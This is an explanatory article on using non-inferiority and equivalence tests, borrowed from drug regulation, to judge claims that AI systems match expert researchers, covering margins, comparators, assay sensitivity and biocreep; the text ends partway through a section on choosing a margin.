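# Non-inferiority and equivalence testing for claims that AI matches expert researchers

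## Why "no significant difference" does not show that AI matches experts

Non-inferiority and equivalence tests are statistical methods used to support claims that one thing performs about as well as another. Drug regulators have relied on them for decades, mostly to compare a new medicine with one already in use. Papers on artificial intelligence now make similar claims when they compare AI systems with human researchers or with systems that human researchers built. For example, *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that three AI agents "perform on par" with Miles, a human-built system for training coding agents, because significance tests "do not distinguish any of them from Miles".

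A parity claim is the claim that an AI system matches human experts. A non-significant result alone cannot support it, because that result can occur when the AI and the experts perform alike or when the study is too small to detect a difference between them. A small study is likely to produce a non-significant result unless the difference is very large.

### What a significance test measures

Suppose an AI system and a group of experts attempt the same tasks, and researchers subtract the human score from the AI score on each task. They use the average difference to estimate the performance gap. Differences here are always AI minus human, and higher scores are better, so a negative difference means the AI did worse.

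A different sample of tasks would have produced a different average difference. The standard error measures how much this average typically varies from sample to sample. It equals the standard deviation of the differences (their spread from task to task) divided by the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it requires four times as many tasks. Researchers can use the average and its standard error to compute a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times, 95% of these intervals would contain the true difference. The interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average when there are many tasks, and more than two when there are few, because researchers can then estimate the spread only roughly.

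An ordinary significance test starts from the null hypothesis that the true difference is zero. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would then produce an average difference at least as far from zero as the one observed. If it is below 5%, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the difference significant, which happens exactly when the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. If the p-value is higher, they fail to reject the null hypothesis. This is much weaker than confirming it, because the data allow zero but also every other value in the interval.

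A type I error is declaring a difference where none exists, and the 5% threshold limits the rate of these errors to 5%. The ordinary test does not limit the rate of type II errors, which are failures to detect a difference that does exist. That rate depends on power, the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size, which in turn depends on how large the difference is, how much the scores vary and how many tasks there are. If a researcher claims parity whenever a test finds "no significant difference", every type II error produces a false claim, and the test sets no limit on how often that happens.

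### Eight tasks and a 30% shortfall

Suppose an AI system's true average score is 30% below the experts'. If the expert score on every task is set to 1, the true difference is −0.30. Suppose also that the differences vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that both sides attempt the same eight tasks. The standard error is then 0.5/√8, or about 0.18. A significant result needs an average difference at least 2.36 standard errors from zero. That is about 0.42 if the sample shows the true spread, which is larger than the real gap of 0.30. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an exact calculation gives 31% power for the paired t-test, the usual test for an average of paired differences, so the study would find no significant difference about 69% of the time.

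So 69% of such studies would find "no significant difference" between the experts and a system that is, by construction, nearly a third worse. A team that observed exactly the true gap and spread would report a difference of −0.30, a p-value of 0.13 and a 95% interval from −0.72 to +0.12. That interval includes both an AI that scores almost three-quarters below the experts and one that scores 12% above them. With four tasks instead of eight, power drops to 14%, so a developer who wanted to claim parity would be more likely to get a nonsignificant result by running a smaller study.

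*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI systems with human experts on eight research tasks, measuring how much computing time each needed to reach a given score. On four of the tasks, it also tested two models without giving them the scoring rule. Their compute efficiency fell to 49% and 40% of its normal level, but neither drop was statistically significant because the 95% intervals (19% to 104% and 13% to 110%) both included 100%, which would mean no change. The paper reports both the size of the drops and their lack of significance, but someone who looked only at the p-values could have concluded that the models do as well without the scoring rule as with it.

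*LLM-based Models for Detecting Emerging Topics in Service Feedback* (2026) describes t-tests on 51 classifications from only 10 pieces of feedback to a tax service. Because the results were non-significant, it concludes that a language model is "statistically indistinguishable" from the service's experts. A comparison this small could miss a sizeable gap, and a non-significant p-value does not show how large a gap the test could have missed.

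### The same mistake in medicine

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes this error in medicine, where trials that showed no significant difference were habitually called "negative". One example is a trial comparing octreotide with sclerotherapy for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they wanted to detect was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

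For the same reason, a non-significant result does not show that a treatment does nothing. Altman and Bland cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five had significant results, but the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in mortality. The non-significant results long delayed recognition of the treatment's value.

The practice continued after the note appeared, and nine years later Alderson (2004) reused its title, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, for an editorial on the same error. Altman and Bland (2004) replied in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, citing a trial from the same issue as the editorial. The trial's investigators had declared that removing children's adenoids was ineffective against ear infections, but the 95% confidence interval was compatible with an 18-percentage-point reduction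 in risk.

By then a remedy existed in the testing of generic drugs. Before approving a generic, a regulator wants evidence that the body absorbs it to much the same degree as the original product. Statisticians used to test the hypothesis of no difference and add a check on power. In the usual form of this practice, as Schuirmann (1987) describes it in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, the analyst tested for a difference at the 5% level and required an estimated power of 80%. The power check screens out the smallest studies, but the more precisely a company measures, the smaller the difference that can cause its application to fail, because with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant. The two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, avoids this by testing directly whether the difference is small enough, and it is now the standard equivalence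 test.

### Reversing the hypotheses

In an equivalence or non-inferiority test, researchers start from the assumption that the AI differs from the experts by an amount that matters, and they need enough data to reject it. Before anyone sees the data, they must set a margin, which is the largest shortfall against the human comparator that would still count as matching. They have to justify its size by arguing what loss would be tolerable in practice, because it can't be derived from a statistical rule.

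Write Δ for the true difference and δ for the size of the margin. The ordinary two-sided test has Δ = 0 as its null hypothesis. The alternatives are these:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Conclusion if the data reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | Δ ≤ 0 | Δ > 0: the AI is better |
| Non-inferiority | Δ ≤ −δ | Δ > −δ: the AI is not worse by more than the margin |
| Equivalence | Δ ≤ −δ or Δ ≥ δ | −δ < Δ < δ: the AI is neither worse nor better by more than the margin |

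An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. One must reject the hypothesis that the AI is worse than the experts by more than the chosen margin, and the other must reject the hypothesis that it is better by more than the chosen margin.

Reversing the hypotheses makes a false parity claim a type I error, so the significance level caps its probability. In the eight-task example, with a margin of 0.20, the system that is 30% worse would pass a non-inferiority test in under 1% of studies. If the researchers instead treated a non-significant difference as parity, they would wrongly claim parity in 69% of studies.

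The protection also makes small studies likely to miss real parity. With the same eight tasks and the same margin, an AI exactly as good as the experts would pass only 16% of the time, because eight tasks measure too coarsely to rule out a 20% shortfall. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, found the same problem when comparing two training methods with two runs each. The methods' scores lay within 0.006 of each other on a detection measure that runs up to 1, which looks like parity by eye, but TOST with a margin of 0.01 did not establish equivalence (p = 0.33). When Knopov and Shvai simulated the experiment with the variation seen in those runs, it passed about 3% of the time, so the negative result was very weak evidence about the methods. Small studies mostly end undecided under these tests, which is a fair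 conclusion because their intervals exclude neither an acceptable nor an unacceptable shortfall.

### Reading an interval against the margin

A reader can reach all of these verdicts from a confidence interval. The AI is superior if the lower limit of the 95% interval is above zero, and non-inferior if that limit is above −δ. Either conclusion carries a 2.5% risk of error, because a 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side. Equivalence conventionally requires the whole 90% interval to lie between −δ and +δ, which corresponds to testing each half of TOST at 5%. Knopov and Shvai give a short proof that the interval and the test always agree. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is stricter and uses the 95% interval for equivalence too. If the comparison is a ratio, AI divided by human, "no difference" is 1 instead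 of zero, and a 20% margin is at 0.8.

A hypothetical chart shows the 95% intervals of five studies as horizontal bars, with AI minus human on the horizontal axis. Vertical lines mark zero, the margin at −0.20, and the additional margin at +0.20 needed for the equivalence test.

| Study | 95% interval | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.04 to +0.36 | AI significantly better | Passed | Not shown |
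| B | −0.12 to +0.10 | No significant difference | Passed | Passed |
| C | −0.16 to −0.04 | AI significantly worse | Passed | Passed |
| D | −0.72 to +0.12 | No significant difference | Undecided | Not shown |
| E | −0.60 to −0.28 | AI significantly worse | Failed: the whole interval lies below the margin | Failed |

The ordinary test gives the same result for B and D, but the two studies support different conclusions. The data in B rule out any shortfall larger than 12%, which is enough to claim that the AI matches the experts to within the margin. The data in D, the eight-task study from the worked example, do not show whether it does.

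In C, the whole bar lies below zero, so the AI is significantly worse than the experts, but it also lies above −0.20, so the AI is non-inferior. Both are true because the study was precise enough to establish a shortfall of between 4% and 16%, and every value in that range is smaller than the loss the researchers had agreed in advance to accept. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes the same case among six sample intervals, although its axis runs the other way (control minus test drug). The agency comments that the new drug "is actually inferior" to the control even while it meets the standard. An AI study with a result like C should report both facts, because "non-inferior" alone would mislead most readers.

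A test can also find that the AI is significantly worse than experts without showing whether the gap exceeds the margin. An interval from −0.35 to −0.05 shows that the AI is worse, but not whether it is worse by more than 20%.

Some AI papers already test similarity in this way. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares cheaper language models with stronger ones on 635 rules, using an equivalence margin of 5 percentage points fixed beforehand. One cheaper configuration was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin. Equivalence with Claude Opus 4.6 held only at a margin of 7 points, and the paper therefore describes this result as "near-parity there, not a match". Even "near-parity" is generous, because the test failed at the margin fixed beforehand. The paper compares AI systems with each other, but the same method could be used to compare AI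 with a group of experts.

### Why the non-inferiority question suits AI research

Non-inferiority trials spread in medicine largely because investigators cannot ethically give some patients a placebo when an effective treatment for a serious illness exists. Instead, they compare the new drug with the established one and test whether it comes close enough. The FDA explains that the usual purpose is to show that the new drug works at all, which it can do without being as effective, "or even nearly as effective", as the established one. The EMA calls the aim of showing that a drug works absolute efficacy. It distinguishes this from relative efficacy, where investigators want to show that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a clinically acceptable amount.

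A claim that AI matches experts is relative, so it needs a margin that sets how much worse than experts the AI can acceptably be. Showing that the AI beats an untrained or trivial solution is not enough. The FDA also stresses that two drugs can look similar because both worked or because neither did. Likewise, an AI system and a group of experts will look well matched if they all fail at tasks that are too hard. Unlike a superiority claim, a similarity claim therefore relies on the assumption that the study could have detected a difference if there was one, which regulators call assay sensitivity.

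The case for testing non-inferiority in AI research is mostly economic. In the experiments of Jaffe and Sherburn, an attempt by the best-performing model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, cost $282 on average, and an attempt by a human expert cost $9,123. A laboratory might gladly accept a system that is slightly worse than its experts at about one-thirtieth of the price, because it could afford many more attempts. It might also accept one that is slightly worse but much faster. Such a system would fail a superiority test, but a non-inferiority test can show that it is worse by no more than the laboratory is willing to accept.

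An equivalence test can fail a model for being better than the experts, which is not a defect. Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline in that study, reaching comparable scores with less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). An equivalence test with a margin of 20% in either direction would not have passed it, only because it may be more than 20% better. *AltRA-Test* (2026) sets out a test of whether a language model can stand in for human annotators (people who label data). Models that were better than the humans passed its non-inferiority test 98.4% of the time, but the pass rate fell to 3.0% when the test also required them not to be better by more than the margin.

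Equivalence, the stricter test, is right for some uses. If researchers want labels that reflect human judgment and its natural variation, a model that is more consistent than people misrepresents them. *AltRA-Test* recommends equivalence for that purpose. Equivalence would also suit an AI system that simulates survey participants, but not one that proposes experiments or trains models, because such a system doesn't need to repeat experts' mistakes.

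## Deciding which experts, tasks and budgets the claim is about

A margin applies to a specific quantity, and "matches expert researchers" doesn't specify one. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave an AI agent five machine-learning problems from recent conference papers, with the papers' own methods removed. The agent ran on GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. It made three attempts at one of the problems, which was to explain the predictions of time-series models. Its best run scored 0.589, 27% higher than the published human method's 0.463, but its average run scored 0.329, 29% lower. On a second version of the same metric, even the agent's best score was 13% below the human one (0.525 against 0.602). The same three runs could therefore support a claim that the AI beat the researchers or that it fell well short of them, depending on the version of the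 metric and whether the claim is about the best run or the average.

Anyone who wants to test a parity claim has to settle five things before collecting data:

- the experts: who counts as one, how many attempt each task and what help they may use
- the tasks
- the budget of time, compute and money on each side
- the outcome scored, including how several runs become one number
- whether the conclusion covers only these tasks or the kind of work they come from

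The EMA, the EU's drug regulator, expects each trial to define its estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. The definition covers the patients, the treatments, the variable, the summary measure and the handling of events such as a patient switching drugs midway. AI studies have such events too. Jaffe and Sherburn treated Claude Opus 5.5's refusal of one of their eight tasks as missing data, and found that the result barely changed when they scored every model on the other seven. Counting the refusal as a failure would also have been defensible, but it would have tested the different claim that a laboratory could give the model any task of this kind.

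The AI system needs an equally exact description, because a model's score depends on the software around it and the experience it carries over from earlier tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks, scoring their solutions from 0 to 1 relative to a deliberately weak starting solution and an expert's reference solution. Giving models their experience from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017, which changed the models' ranking.

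With all five settled, the claim is specific enough that a study could show it to be false. It might read, "On research problems that one graphics processor can handle and a script can score, this agent's average run trails the average unaided expert by no more than the margin when each has 40 hours of computing."

### How far the conclusion reaches

The narrowest claim covers only the tasks in the study. Most readers will assume a broader claim about the kind of work those tasks come from, which is more uncertain. In the earlier example of eight tasks, the differences between AI and experts vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.5. If researchers repeated each task often enough to know both sides' average scores exactly, they would know the average difference on those eight tasks without error. Their estimate for the broader kind of work would still have the standard error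 of about 0.18 calculated earlier. That error comes from the choice of tasks, so more runs per task cannot reduce it.

A broad claim also needs tasks that resemble the work it covers. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 conference papers, cut them to 90 with a language model and fixed rules, and picked five by hand. They wanted varied problems that could be scored objectively and run on modest hardware. Five hand-picked problems are not a random sample of machine-learning research, so an interval computed from them does not extend to the whole field, though the selection criteria are sensible for a benchmark. Jaffe and Sherburn designed their tasks to be easy to verify and to give quick feedback, and they acknowledge that this may overstate how far AI has automated research judgment.

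A claim about the particular experts in a study is also narrower than a claim about experts like them, and two or three volunteers per task provide little evidence about the wider group.

### Budgets and outcomes

Researchers can give experts and AI equal hours, equal computing or equal money, but rarely all three. Jaffe and Sherburn gave experts and models the same limits of 40 hours on one processor and 120 hours overall, but their costs still differed thirtyfold, as described earlier. They suggest that agents could do substantially better if allowed to spend what the experts cost. Equal time limits can also hide large differences in cost between AI systems. Li and colleagues gave every model the same number of hours on a given task, yet the average cost per task was about $90 for Claude Opus 4.7 and about $4 for LongCat-2.0.

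Extra budget may help one side more than the other. Garikaparthi and colleagues doubled the agent's limits by giving its best run on each task another 12 hours and another $10, but the results did not improve. If experts keep making progress over the same period, an agent that matches them at 12 hours will be behind at 24. It also matters whether the computing comes as a longer run or a larger cluster. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a larger cluster only allows more experiments per round. A parity claim should therefore state the budget at which it holds.

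The choice of outcome can change the conclusion even when the runs stay the same. The leading models in that study have doubled their performance relative to the experts every 3.0 months since December 2025, if performance is measured by the computing time needed to reach a given score. If it is measured by final score, the doubling time has been 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Forecasts of when AI will match experts would give very different dates depending on which measure they used.

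### Which humans to compare with

The average expert is the natural comparator for a laboratory deciding whether to give a project to an AI system or to another member of staff. The average has to include the attempts that went badly. It also depends on who took part, since people working outside their specialty will lower it. To guard against that, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited people with research experience in each task's field and paid them to study the literature for 4 to 16 hours before starting.

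The best of several experts is a harder comparator, suited to testing whether AI equals what a team would get by having several people try a task and keeping the best result. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best of at least two experts on each task.

A published system built by humans, such as Miles in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, can serve as the comparator without the cost of recruiting experts. It usually reflects far more work than a paid participant could do in a few days. It is also a selected success, because researchers seldom publish their failures. The five problems in the benchmark by Garikaparthi and colleagues came from papers that conferences had singled out for distinction, so an AI that falls short of those methods might still match most experts. An AI that matches those methods may have drawn on the published solutions. The team blocked 160 web addresses related to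 the papers and cut off search results at October 2024, but it had no such control over the experts, whose methods were taken as published. Nobody knows how well those experts would have done within the agent's limit of 12 hours and $10.

Experts who use AI are arguably the right comparator for a laboratory today. When the aim is to show that a new drug compares well with an existing one, the EMA considers the best available treatment the comparator of most interest. For many laboratories, the best available option is a researcher with an AI assistant. The experts in Jaffe and Sherburn had some AI help, because an AI coding agent implemented every experiment for people and models alike. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the study compares research judgment.

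AI assistance for the experts can also make a model appear to match them when it doesn't. If experts mostly submit what a model suggests, the study is close to comparing that model with itself. The EMA warns of a similar problem in drug trials, where patients on the weaker drug may take more additional medication, which can hide the difference between the two drugs. Researchers who allow AI assistance should record how much the experts used, and those who forbid it should check that the experts complied.

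### What taking the best of several does to the gap

If experts' scores on a task follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the better of two experts scores σ/√π, or 0.56σ, above the mean on average, and the best of three scores 3σ/(2√π), or 0.85σ, above it. The larger of two scores, X and Y, equals (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2. The first term averages μ. The difference X − Y is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ√2, and the average absolute value of such a variable is its standard deviation times √(2/π), so the second term averages σ/√π.

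The table applies this to experts who average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25 between attempts. The last column gives the difference that a study would find, on average, for an AI exactly as good as the average expert.

| Experts per task | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Apparent difference, AI minus human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.21 |
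| 5 | 1.16 | −0.29 |
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.38 |

With a margin of 0.20, this AI would match the average expert but fall outside the margin against the best of three, and a larger study would only make that failure more certain. It would be wrong to report the failure as a result about "experts" in general, so a paper should state the number of experts per task wherever it states the claim. If some tasks had two experts and others had four, the standard also varied from task to task.

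Reporting the AI's best run causes the opposite error. If an AI averages 0.79, with the same spread of 0.25 between runs, the best of three runs has an expected score of 1.00. Comparing that score with the average expert's hides a 21% shortfall, and adding tasks does not correct the error.

Scores from real runs are not always normally distributed, so the best run can exceed the average by more than the normal formula predicts. One problem in the benchmark by Garikaparthi and colleagues is continual learning, in which a model must learn new categories one after another without forgetting the old ones. The agent's accuracy over three runs averaged 30.75, with a standard deviation of 37.39. Its best run reached 80.42, and the published human method scored 88.01. The agent's best run was therefore 91% of the human score, while its average was 35%. The normal formula predicts a gap of about 32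 points between the best of three runs and the average, but the actual gap was 50 points, because one run worked and the other two averaged only about 6 points. Across all five problems, the agent's average score was 39% of the human score, against 76% for the best of three.

Taking the best of three on both sides cancels the distortion if the spreads are equal. But if the AI's runs have a standard deviation of 0.40 and the experts' attempts 0.25, the AI still gains about 0.13 from its greater inconsistency alone.

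A parity claim can be about running an agent three times and keeping one result, provided the study counts all three runs in the agent's budget and picks the winner using only information a laboratory would have. Jaffe and Sherburn follow this principle within a run. The model has only validation scores when it picks its final submission, which is then scored on a hidden test set. Picking the best of several finished runs by their final test scores uses information that no laboratory would have when choosing.

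### When a study cannot tell good work from poor

A study can support a parity claim only if it has assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a real difference. Even well-designed trials can lack it. In depression, anxiety, insomnia and pain, they often fail to distinguish an effective drug from a placebo, and the FDA warns that non-inferiority trials of treatments for these conditions may be uninformative.

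Easy tasks can produce false parity through a ceiling effect, in which both sides score near the maximum even though one is better. In Li and colleagues' results, the best and worst of seven models differed by 0.150 on puzzles, where most models scored high, and by 0.403 on tasks that required fast low-level code for graphics processors. Reporting the best of three runs narrowed the gap on puzzles to 0.074, so a margin of 0.10 would have been wide enough to call the weakest model a match for the strongest. Over all 36 tasks, the same change cut the gap from 0.237 to 0.122, so best-of-three reporting can hide differences between models as well as raise their scores.

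On some outcomes, poor work scores nearly as high as expert work. In the continual-learning problem, the files supplied to the agent included an older method that scores 86.75, which is 98.6% of the new method's 88.01. An agent could submit the older method unchanged and appear to have almost matched the published research. On four of the five problems, the supplied method reaches at least 95% of the human score on every metric reported, so it would pass with a 5% margin. The agent's 91% looks much less impressive given that it is below what the agent had at the start. A scale that puts the weak solution at 0 and the expert at 1, like the one Jaffe and Sherburn use for final scores, shows this.

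Pass-or-fail outcomes lose information in a similar way. The agent produced a valid result on the main part of the problem in 12 of 15 runs, but it beat the supplied method in only one run. Any comparison based on valid results would have looked favourable. The EMA advises against turning continuous measurements into a yes-or-no response because a sensitive measure is more likely to reveal a difference.

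Unmotivated experts lower the human score. They may stop early because they receive a flat fee, struggle with unfamiliar software or drop out after a bad start, so an AI can match a score that they would normally exceed. The FDA notes that poor compliance, high dropout and inadequate measurement tend to make a superiority trial fail but can make a non-inferiority trial succeed when it should not. A developer hoping to show parity therefore has little incentive to fix these problems.

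### Why random scoring noise is a different problem

Random scoring errors that push scores up as often as down make the differences between AI and expert scores vary more, which widens the interval and makes parity harder to show. They do not bring the two averages closer together. In the eight-task example, an AI equal to the experts had a 16% chance of passing with a margin of 0.20. Adding scoring noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as the existing variation, raises the standard error from 0.18 to 0.25 and cuts that chance to about 10%.

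The exception is a margin set in standard deviations. In the original example the standard deviation is 0.50, so a margin of 0.20 equals 0.4 standard deviations. The added noise raises the standard deviation to 0.71, which widens the margin to 0.28. An AI with a true shortfall of 0.25 is now inside the margin instead of outside it, although neither the AI nor the experts changed. With enough noise, almost any shortfall would become acceptable. Setting the margin in the units of the score avoids this.

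When judges choose between two options, their errors shrink the measured gap between AI and experts. Suppose careful judges would prefer the experts' work in 70% of pairs. If judges guess at random on half of the pairs, they will prefer it in only 60%. The outcome then has lower assay sensitivity, meaning it is less able to detect a real difference. Collecting more judgments of the same quality will narrow the uncertainty around 60% without moving the estimate toward 70%.

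### Checks to build into the study

The EMA regards a three-arm trial, with the new drug, the established drug and a placebo, as scientifically the best design, but giving patients a placebo is often unethical. AI researchers face no such obstacle. They can submit a trivial solution or run an old model on the same tasks for little more than the cost of computing, which makes it hard to excuse a parity study without these checks:

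- Score a floor, meaning a weak or untrained solution. Experts should beat it clearly, and by about as much as earlier results would suggest.
- Include a weaker model and see whether the study tells it apart from the experts. It should be worse than them by roughly the margin, because detecting a hopeless model shows only that the study can detect enormous gaps.
- Count how many attempts reach the maximum score. If many do, the tasks are too easy to support the claim.
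- Give the graders some deliberately damaged work, without telling them, and check that they mark it down.
- Record the experts' hours, dropouts and use of AI, and compare their results with what they or similar people have achieved elsewhere.
- Rerun any published system that serves as the comparator. Garikaparthi and colleagues put the withheld methods back into their test environments and reproduced the published scores with small deviations.

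A study that fails one of these checks cannot support a claim that the AI and the experts are alike, though it may still support a claim that the AI is better if the experts made a proper attempt.

### Old human scores and drifting standards

Human attempts are expensive, so researchers like to reuse them. Reusing them depends on what regulators call the constancy assumption, that the comparator would perform now as it did in the earlier studies. The FDA gives the example of ACE inhibitors for heart failure, which proved effective when doctors added them to the treatments of the day. Other drugs have since become standard, and nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors would have the same effect alongside them. A human score recorded two years ago has the same weakness. Experts now have better software, solutions to the tasks may have appeared online, and a revised scoring script may give the same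 work a different score.

Whether the gap between AI and experts has stayed constant can depend on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose better tools raise the experts' score from 40 to 60 and the AI's from 36 to 54. The ratio stays at 0.90, but the AI's deficit grows from 4 points to 6. The FDA recommends considering which measure has been stable across past studies. In trials of drugs that prevent heart attacks and deaths, relative effects have usually been more stable than absolute ones. AI researchers would need repeated human baselines to find out which measure is more stable for their tasks, and few have them.

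Shortfalls can accumulate when each new system is compared with the last one that passed rather than with humans. If model A is worse than humans by up to the margin, and model B is worse than A by up to the margin, B could be two margins worse than humans, or 0.40 worse with a margin of 0.20. If the margin is instead a ratio, with each system required to score at least 0.8 times as much as the one before, a system could score only 0.64 times the human score after two comparisons and 0.51 times after three, even though every comparison passed.

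Regulators call this drift biocreep. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the auditors of the US Congress on how the FDA uses non-inferiority trials, discussed the concern that successive generations of drugs could become less and less effective, until regulators approve some no better than a placebo. According to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010), the auditors found no evidence that this had happened. Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated the process in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2010) and found it rare, except when the constancy assumption failed.

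This is only partly reassuring for AI. New models are usually better than old ones, so a long run of slightly worse systems is unlikely. Constancy is the weak point, because after the original comparison developers update or withdraw the older model, change the software around it and move to new tasks. Any of these can change how the older model performs relative to humans.

Even without drift, showing that A is non-inferior to humans and that B is non-inferior to A does not show that B is non-inferior to humans. Suppose one large study puts A at 0.05 below humans with a standard error of 0.07, and a separate study puts B at 0.05 below A with the same standard error. The lower limit of each 95% interval is about −0.19, so both pass with a margin of 0.20. The estimate for B against humans is then −0.10, with a standard error of √(0.07² + 0.07²), or about 0.10. The FDA gives the same formula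 for an indirect comparison with placebo. The 95% interval runs from about −0.29 to +0.09, which includes −0.20, so the comparison of B with humans is inconclusive.

Comparing a new model with an older one is still useful, particularly when the new one scores so far above or below humans that a direct comparison with them is uninformative. Jaffe and Sherburn chain reference models together for that reason. But a parity claim made through such a chain has to account for the error in every link and be judged against a single margin, measured from human performance. If the original human attempts are still usable, it is simpler to run the new model on the same tasks and compare its results directly with those attempts.

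## Choosing the margin

The examples so far have mostly used a margin of 0.20 without justifying it. Drug regulators derive a margin by estimating how much better the established drug is than a placebo, then deciding how much of that advantage a new drug may lose. Researchers can do the same for an AI study if they have scored a floor (a weak or untrained solution) as well as the human work. This keeps them from declaring that an AI system matches experts when it barely beats the floor. They still have to judge separately whether a loss inside the margin is small enough to ignore.

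### From past trials to a margin

The EMA's draft guideline works through an invented example. In past trials, patients on the established drug scored 13 points higher than patients on placebo, on a scale where higher is better, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 16. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Pool the past trials to estimate the comparator's effect over placebo, which is 13 points.
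2. Take the confidence limit nearest zero as M1, the comparator's whole assured advantage. Here M1 is 10.
3. Decide what fraction of that advantage the new drug must preserve. The example requires 60%.
4. Multiply M1 by the fraction that may be lost. This gives M2, the margin for the new trial: 0.4 × 10 = 4 points.
5. Run the new trial and check that the lower limit of the 95% interval for new drug minus established drug is above −4.

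In the example the new drug scores 5 points higher than the established one, with an interval from −1 to 11. The lower limit of −1 is above −4, so the drug passes.

Using the confidence limit in the second step guards against overestimating the established drug's effect. Suppose the true effect is 10 points, but the analyst sets M1 at the estimate of 13. A new drug that is 12 points worse than the established one would fall within M1, even though it is 2 points worse than placebo.

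Preserving a fraction of the comparator's effect also protects mainly against a failure of constancy (the assumption that the comparator works as well now as it did in the past trials). It can't correct for a biased choice of trials. The analyst knows the old results when choosing which ones to pool, and leaving out the disappointing ones raises M1. The EMA therefore wants a systematic search for past trials, with the selection documented before the new trial starts.

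### The fixed-margin and synthesis methods

The five steps make up the fixed-margin method, so called because M2 is a fixed number by the time the new trial begins. The alternative is the synthesis method, which combines the old and new results in one calculation. Write T for the new drug, C for the established one, P for placebo and q for the fraction to preserve. The analyst estimates

(T − C) + (1 − q)(C − P)

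and checks that its 95% interval lies above zero. T − C comes from the new trial and C − P from the old ones. In the example this is 5 + 0.4 × 13 = 10.2, with an interval from 4.1 to 16.3, so the drug passes this test too.

The methods differ in how they combine the two standard errors, which are 3.06 for the new trial and 1.53 for the old ones. The synthesis method takes the square root of the sum of their squares, as in the earlier calculation for a chain of models. The fixed-margin method in effect adds them directly, which always gives a larger total. The combined standard error for comparing the new drug with placebo is 3.42 under the synthesis method and 4.59 under the fixed-margin method.

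The difference can change whether a drug passes. If the new drug had scored 1.5 points higher than the established one, with the same standard errors, its lower limit would have been −4.5 and it would have failed against the margin of 4. Under the synthesis method, the lower limit would have been 0.6 and the drug would have passed.

### The statisticians' objections

The FDA preferred the fixed-margin method in its 2010 draft guidance, and a federation of more than 2,000 statisticians linked to the European drug industry objected. Huitfeldt and Hummel (2011) set out the federation's case in *The draft FDA guideline on non-inferiority clinical trials*.

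Their main complaint was that M2 creates a double standard. A company that tests its drug against placebo only has to beat placebo, but a company that tests against an established drug also has to preserve part of that drug's effect. They argued that if the existence of a good treatment justifies a stricter standard, that standard should apply whatever the trial design, and that meeting M1 should be enough to show that a drug works. Otherwise approval could depend on which drug came first. A drug that was superior to placebo, and numerically better than the approved one, could still be refused because its trial had not ruled out a loss of effect larger than M2.

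They also objected that the fixed-margin method is too conservative, because it treats the established drug's effect as if it were known to equal the least favourable end of its interval. They warned that this would keep effective drugs off the market. They wanted the synthesis method, which uses all the data more efficiently and avoids the partly subjective choice of a margin.

In its draft, the FDA valued the extra conservatism as protection if constancy fails. The EMA accepts that it gives some protection but points out that the amount is unknown before the new trial, because it depends on that trial's standard error. A stronger argument for the fixed margin is that it is in the units of the outcome. Doctors can judge before the trial whether patients would mind losing 4 points, and regulators can hold several new drugs to the same margin.

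That argument is decisive for parity claims. The complaint about a double standard rests on the assumption that the real aim is to beat placebo, but a claim that AI matches experts is a comparison with the experts. A developer who only wants to show that a system beats the floor can compare it with the floor directly. The synthesis method can test whether a system preserves a chosen fraction of the experts' advantage, but it doesn't provide a margin in score units that anyone could judge tolerable or not.

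The FDA's final 2016 guidance kept both M1 and M2 and still recommends the fixed-margin method for M1. The EMA's 2025 draft sets different requirements for different aims. If a company wants to show that its drug works at all, it can use a fixed margin, or the synthesis method with sufficient justification, and should normally show that the drug preserves clearly more than 0% of the comparator's effect. If it wants to show that its drug is not unacceptably worse than another, it needs a fixed margin with a clinical justification. Setting the margin as a fraction of the comparator's effect is not enough justification by itself, because losing a large part of that effect may be unacceptable for patients even when the effect is large.

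### A margin for a research task

Zhou and colleagues supply the numbers for a similar calculation in machine learning. One of their tasks is mid-training, a stage between a language model's initial training and its final tuning. An agent gets a small model, a large collection of text and 12 hours on four processors. Every resulting model then gets the same five hours of reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers. The score is the model's average accuracy on three tests, covering mathematics, programming and science.

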